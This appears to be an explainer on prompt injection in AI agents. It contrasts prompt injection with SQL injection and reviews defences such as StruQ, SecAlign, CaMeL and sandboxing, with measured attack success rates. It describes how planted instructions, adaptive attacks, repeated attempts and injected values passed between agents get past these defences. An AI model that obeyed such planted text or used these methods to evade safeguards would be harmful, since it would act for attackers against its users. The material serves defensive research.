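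The model may still follow an instruction on that page. A database engine handles values and operators differently, and no value can change that. A model uses every token in the same way, to calculate the probabilities of the next one. The role marker only influences that calculation, to a degree that depends on training.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) turns this into a proof. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network, and current models generally use the same embeddings for trusted and untrusted text. The proof has three parts:

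- The shared representation does not reliably preserve where a token came from.
- Untrusted tokens enter the same calculations that determine what the model does.
- A finite amount of training cannot cover the endless ways of wording an instruction.

Such a model therefore cannot prevent every prompt injection unless something enforces a separation. The theorem still allows a low failure rate, and it does not cover systems that enforce the boundary outside the model.

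### The comparison with SQL injection

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both involve joining trusted and untrusted text, as he recalls in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that the comparison is dangerous. SQL injection can be fixed at its root because databases distinguish data from instructions. A model only predicts the next token, so marking some text as data adds a distinction that the technology itself lacks. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

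The article's preferred term is "confused deputy", which in computer security means a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers should therefore make attacks less likely and less harmful, and should not use a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

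David C's supporting claim that SQL injection is now rare in websites is too strong, since SQL injection came second in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. The main contrast still holds, because the remedy works wherever programmers use it.

Others still use the analogy to guide design. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, observe that the most robust defense against each earlier form of injection was to pass control and data separately, and propose doing the same for models. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, draw a similar lesson from the history, that changing the structure worked where recognizing bad input had failed. They accept that natural language has no suitable grammar and conclude that the separation must come from outside the model.

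*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on agents that use databases, also acknowledges that escaping is enough for SQL but not for prompts. It still treats a prompt as a fixed template with a query result as its parameter, so that developers can write rules about which data may enter the prompt.

The two sides recommend similar defences. David C also wants safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgement, and cites the paper that introduced CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind. The two sides differ mainly over what a web developer will conclude from the comparison with SQL injection. The comparison correctly identifies the cause, but a developer who has fixed SQL injection by using a question mark as a placeholder in a query may expect an equally simple fix for prompt injection.

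### Training a model on separate channels

StruQ's front end puts the developer's prompt and the outside data into separate sections, marked with reserved tokens, and deletes any text in the data that imitates the markers. StruQ also trains the model on examples in this format. Half are ordinary, and most of the others have an extra instruction in the data section and a correct answer that doesn't follow it. For example, if the prompt asks for a recipe and the data are "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?", the model should give an omelette recipe without answering the question about yoga.

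Chen and colleagues tested this on two models with seven billion parameters each. Attacks written by hand succeeded at most 2% of the time. Attacks that a program optimized for each case succeeded 9% to 58% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% on the undefended models. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

The front end fails the round trip for some harmless text. Its filter also deletes every `##`, which Markdown uses for headings, so a document the user wants summarized can reach the model without its heading marks. Deleting characters is simpler than escaping them, but it can make different inputs identical.

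A successor, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer an answer to the real prompt over an answer to the planted one. *Meta-SecAlign* reports that this made larger models much worse at agent tasks. The training examples always put the planted instruction last, so a model could learn to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the model returned nothing.

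Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning and trained the model on its own answers. They tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with versions that contain planted instructions. Attack success fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. The model completed 84.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 15.5% when the planted instructions always came last. Across eight tests of usefulness, the largest loss relative to the undefended model was 2.7 percentage points.

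Attackers who know the defence do much better. Narisetty and colleagues summarize later studies in which such attackers succeeded nearly every time against StruQ in one test, up to 88% of the time against SecAlign, and 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. In a test on coding agents, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

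If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate after *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k*

This gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, evidently because repeated attempts don't work in some situations, but repetition still raises a small failure rate to a large one.

### Fixing the program before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves the model unchanged and puts the boundary in ordinary software. It builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no outside text, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools, and can only return a value to the program.

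If a user asks for a reminder to Bob, whose address is in the latest email, the program might look like this, adapted from Willison:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

The program exists before anything reads the email, so the email's contents can change the value of `address` but cannot add a fourth line. The program is much like a prepared statement, in which the database parses the query before outside values fill its blanks.

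A wrong value can still do harm, for example by sending the reminder to a stranger. CaMeL's interpreter therefore tags every value with its sources and who may read it. A policy written in Python inspects these tags before each tool call and allows or refuses the call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Here, `address` comes from an email, so the policy might require the user's approval.

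Because the plan is a program in a known language, other software can also analyse it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a finite-state machine and check it against rules such as "no one disconnects a computer from the network without approval". If a path through the program breaks a rule, the privileged model gets that path as feedback and can repair the plan before any tool runs.

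Narisetty and colleagues report that, in the original evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was meant to stop succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, for the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that it also took 10 to 100 times as long as an undefended agent.

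### Later tests of CaMeL

Other researchers have mostly confirmed that CaMeL is secure, but found that it interferes with ordinary tasks more than first reported. In *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of five models it caused the largest drop in the number of ordinary tasks completed.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without its policy checks, only a few attacks succeeded, so much of CaMeL's protection comes from fixing the program early. Adding the checks blocked every attack, but it also caused much of CaMeL's loss of usefulness, roughly halving the number of completed tasks, to 18 of 48 attempts.

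They also built an agent in a new programming language that tracks the source of every value and has security theorems checked by the proof assistant Lean. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its checks. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on the same task, in which the user tells the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies. Tracking a value's source cannot show whether such a payment is legitimate, because the user has let the file determine the payment.

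The choice of model also matters. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, down from 59.4% without a defence, and used more than three times as many tokens. With one model, 68% of runs never produced a working program. CaMeL relies on a model to write code for an interpreter, so it is also vulnerable to errors in that code, although a program that doesn't run does no damage.

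Xu and colleagues propose a simpler scheme for small models. The agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text. Ordinary code then permits an action only if the recipient, amount or other deciding value appears exactly in the user's request, or if the user confirms it. No attack succeeded, and the scheme used 18% as many tokens as CaMeL, but it completed few tasks. The scheme does not restrict the body of a message.

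CaMeL lowers task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test with planted instructions, CaMeL reduced average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%.

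The remaining attacks all got through because one agent had pasted an outside value into its request to another, which then took the whole request as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues removed this weakness with a message of two parts:

```
message   = "Send the provided content to the recipient."
variables = {"recipient": "Dora", "content": feedback}
```

The receiving agent's privileged model reads only `message`, and the values stay in `variables` until the program runs. This separates values from English instructions in the same way that a parameterized query separates a name like O'Neill from the SQL command. No attack succeeded after the change, and task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

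Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested such designs mostly against fixed sets of attacks. The trained defences also looked strong until attackers adapted to them. A fixed program is probably harder to attack than a trained habit, because the attacker has to get past a rule rather than a tendency, but few people have seriously tried to break one.

A more basic limit is that in some tasks the right action depends on outside text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of adding an event to a calendar if an email is a meeting request. A program can include that condition in advance, but it can't include one for everything an agent might find. A coding agent is an extreme case, because it usually has to read an error message before anyone can know which command should come next. Asking the user to approve each doubtful step restores some flexibility, but the check fails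 if the user starts approving everything without reading it.

### When no persuasion is needed

Prompt injection requires the model to follow the outside text, but a quoting error can let that text take effect even if the model doesn't follow it. If a stranger's bug report has the title "Crash when `date` is missing" and the agent copies it into a double-quoted commit message, the shell runs `date`. The agent did what its user wanted and treated the title as data, so the command belongs in the bottom left of the table.

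Training the model to ignore instructions in data doesn't help, because the model didn't overlook anything it should have noticed or obey anything it shouldn't have. The title contains no instruction in English, so a filter for instructions would let it through. This gap is easy to miss when an agent scores well on prompt injection tests.

CaMeL's tags could help if the title passes through the interpreter as a value. The tag stays with the title when the interpreter copies it, so a policy could block any shell command built partly from untrusted text. That policy would also block many commands containing harmless bug titles. Passing the message to Git as a typed argument avoids blocking them.

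The tags also cannot protect against a tool that pastes an approved argument into a command string. An agent that handles other people's text therefore needs both to protect its decisions from that text and to construct its strings correctly.

### Sandboxes and restricted accounts

Neither kind of failure has a complete remedy, so developers also limit what a bad command can reach. One way is to use a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program can use only certain files, devices and connections. Von Hippel and Miyazono suggest giving a database tool a temporary copy of the database, or running an agent's code on a service without network access. Developers can also restrict an account's permissions. For example, a database can refuse all deletions from a read-only account.

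These limits apply whatever the cause. A read-only account blocks a deletion whether it results from a misplaced quotation mark or from instructions in a web page. In the June and July incidents, a sandbox containing only the project would have confined the loss to the project, unless a command escaped the sandbox. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that the job-advertisement chatbot had no such limit, so outside visitors could reach every table through it.

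However, a sandbox doesn't change how a command is parsed. Bash expands the backticks in a commit message inside a container just as it does outside, and Git saves the damaged message. If the agent then pushes its work to the shared repository, the damaged message goes with it. A temporary copy of a database has the same limitation if somebody wants to keep the changes.

A sandbox does not correct the agent's purpose either. Tallam and Miller point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that it does not prevent misuse of a permitted function, so an agent that is allowed to send email can send the wrong email. They work for a security company and argue for finer controls, but the point holds for any permission that the task requires.

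David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's bug report could then do only what the stranger could do, and on most projects a stranger can't commit a fix. A developer could have the agent prepare the change in a sandbox and let a person with the necessary rights commit it. That person would have to read the change carefully, including the commit message.
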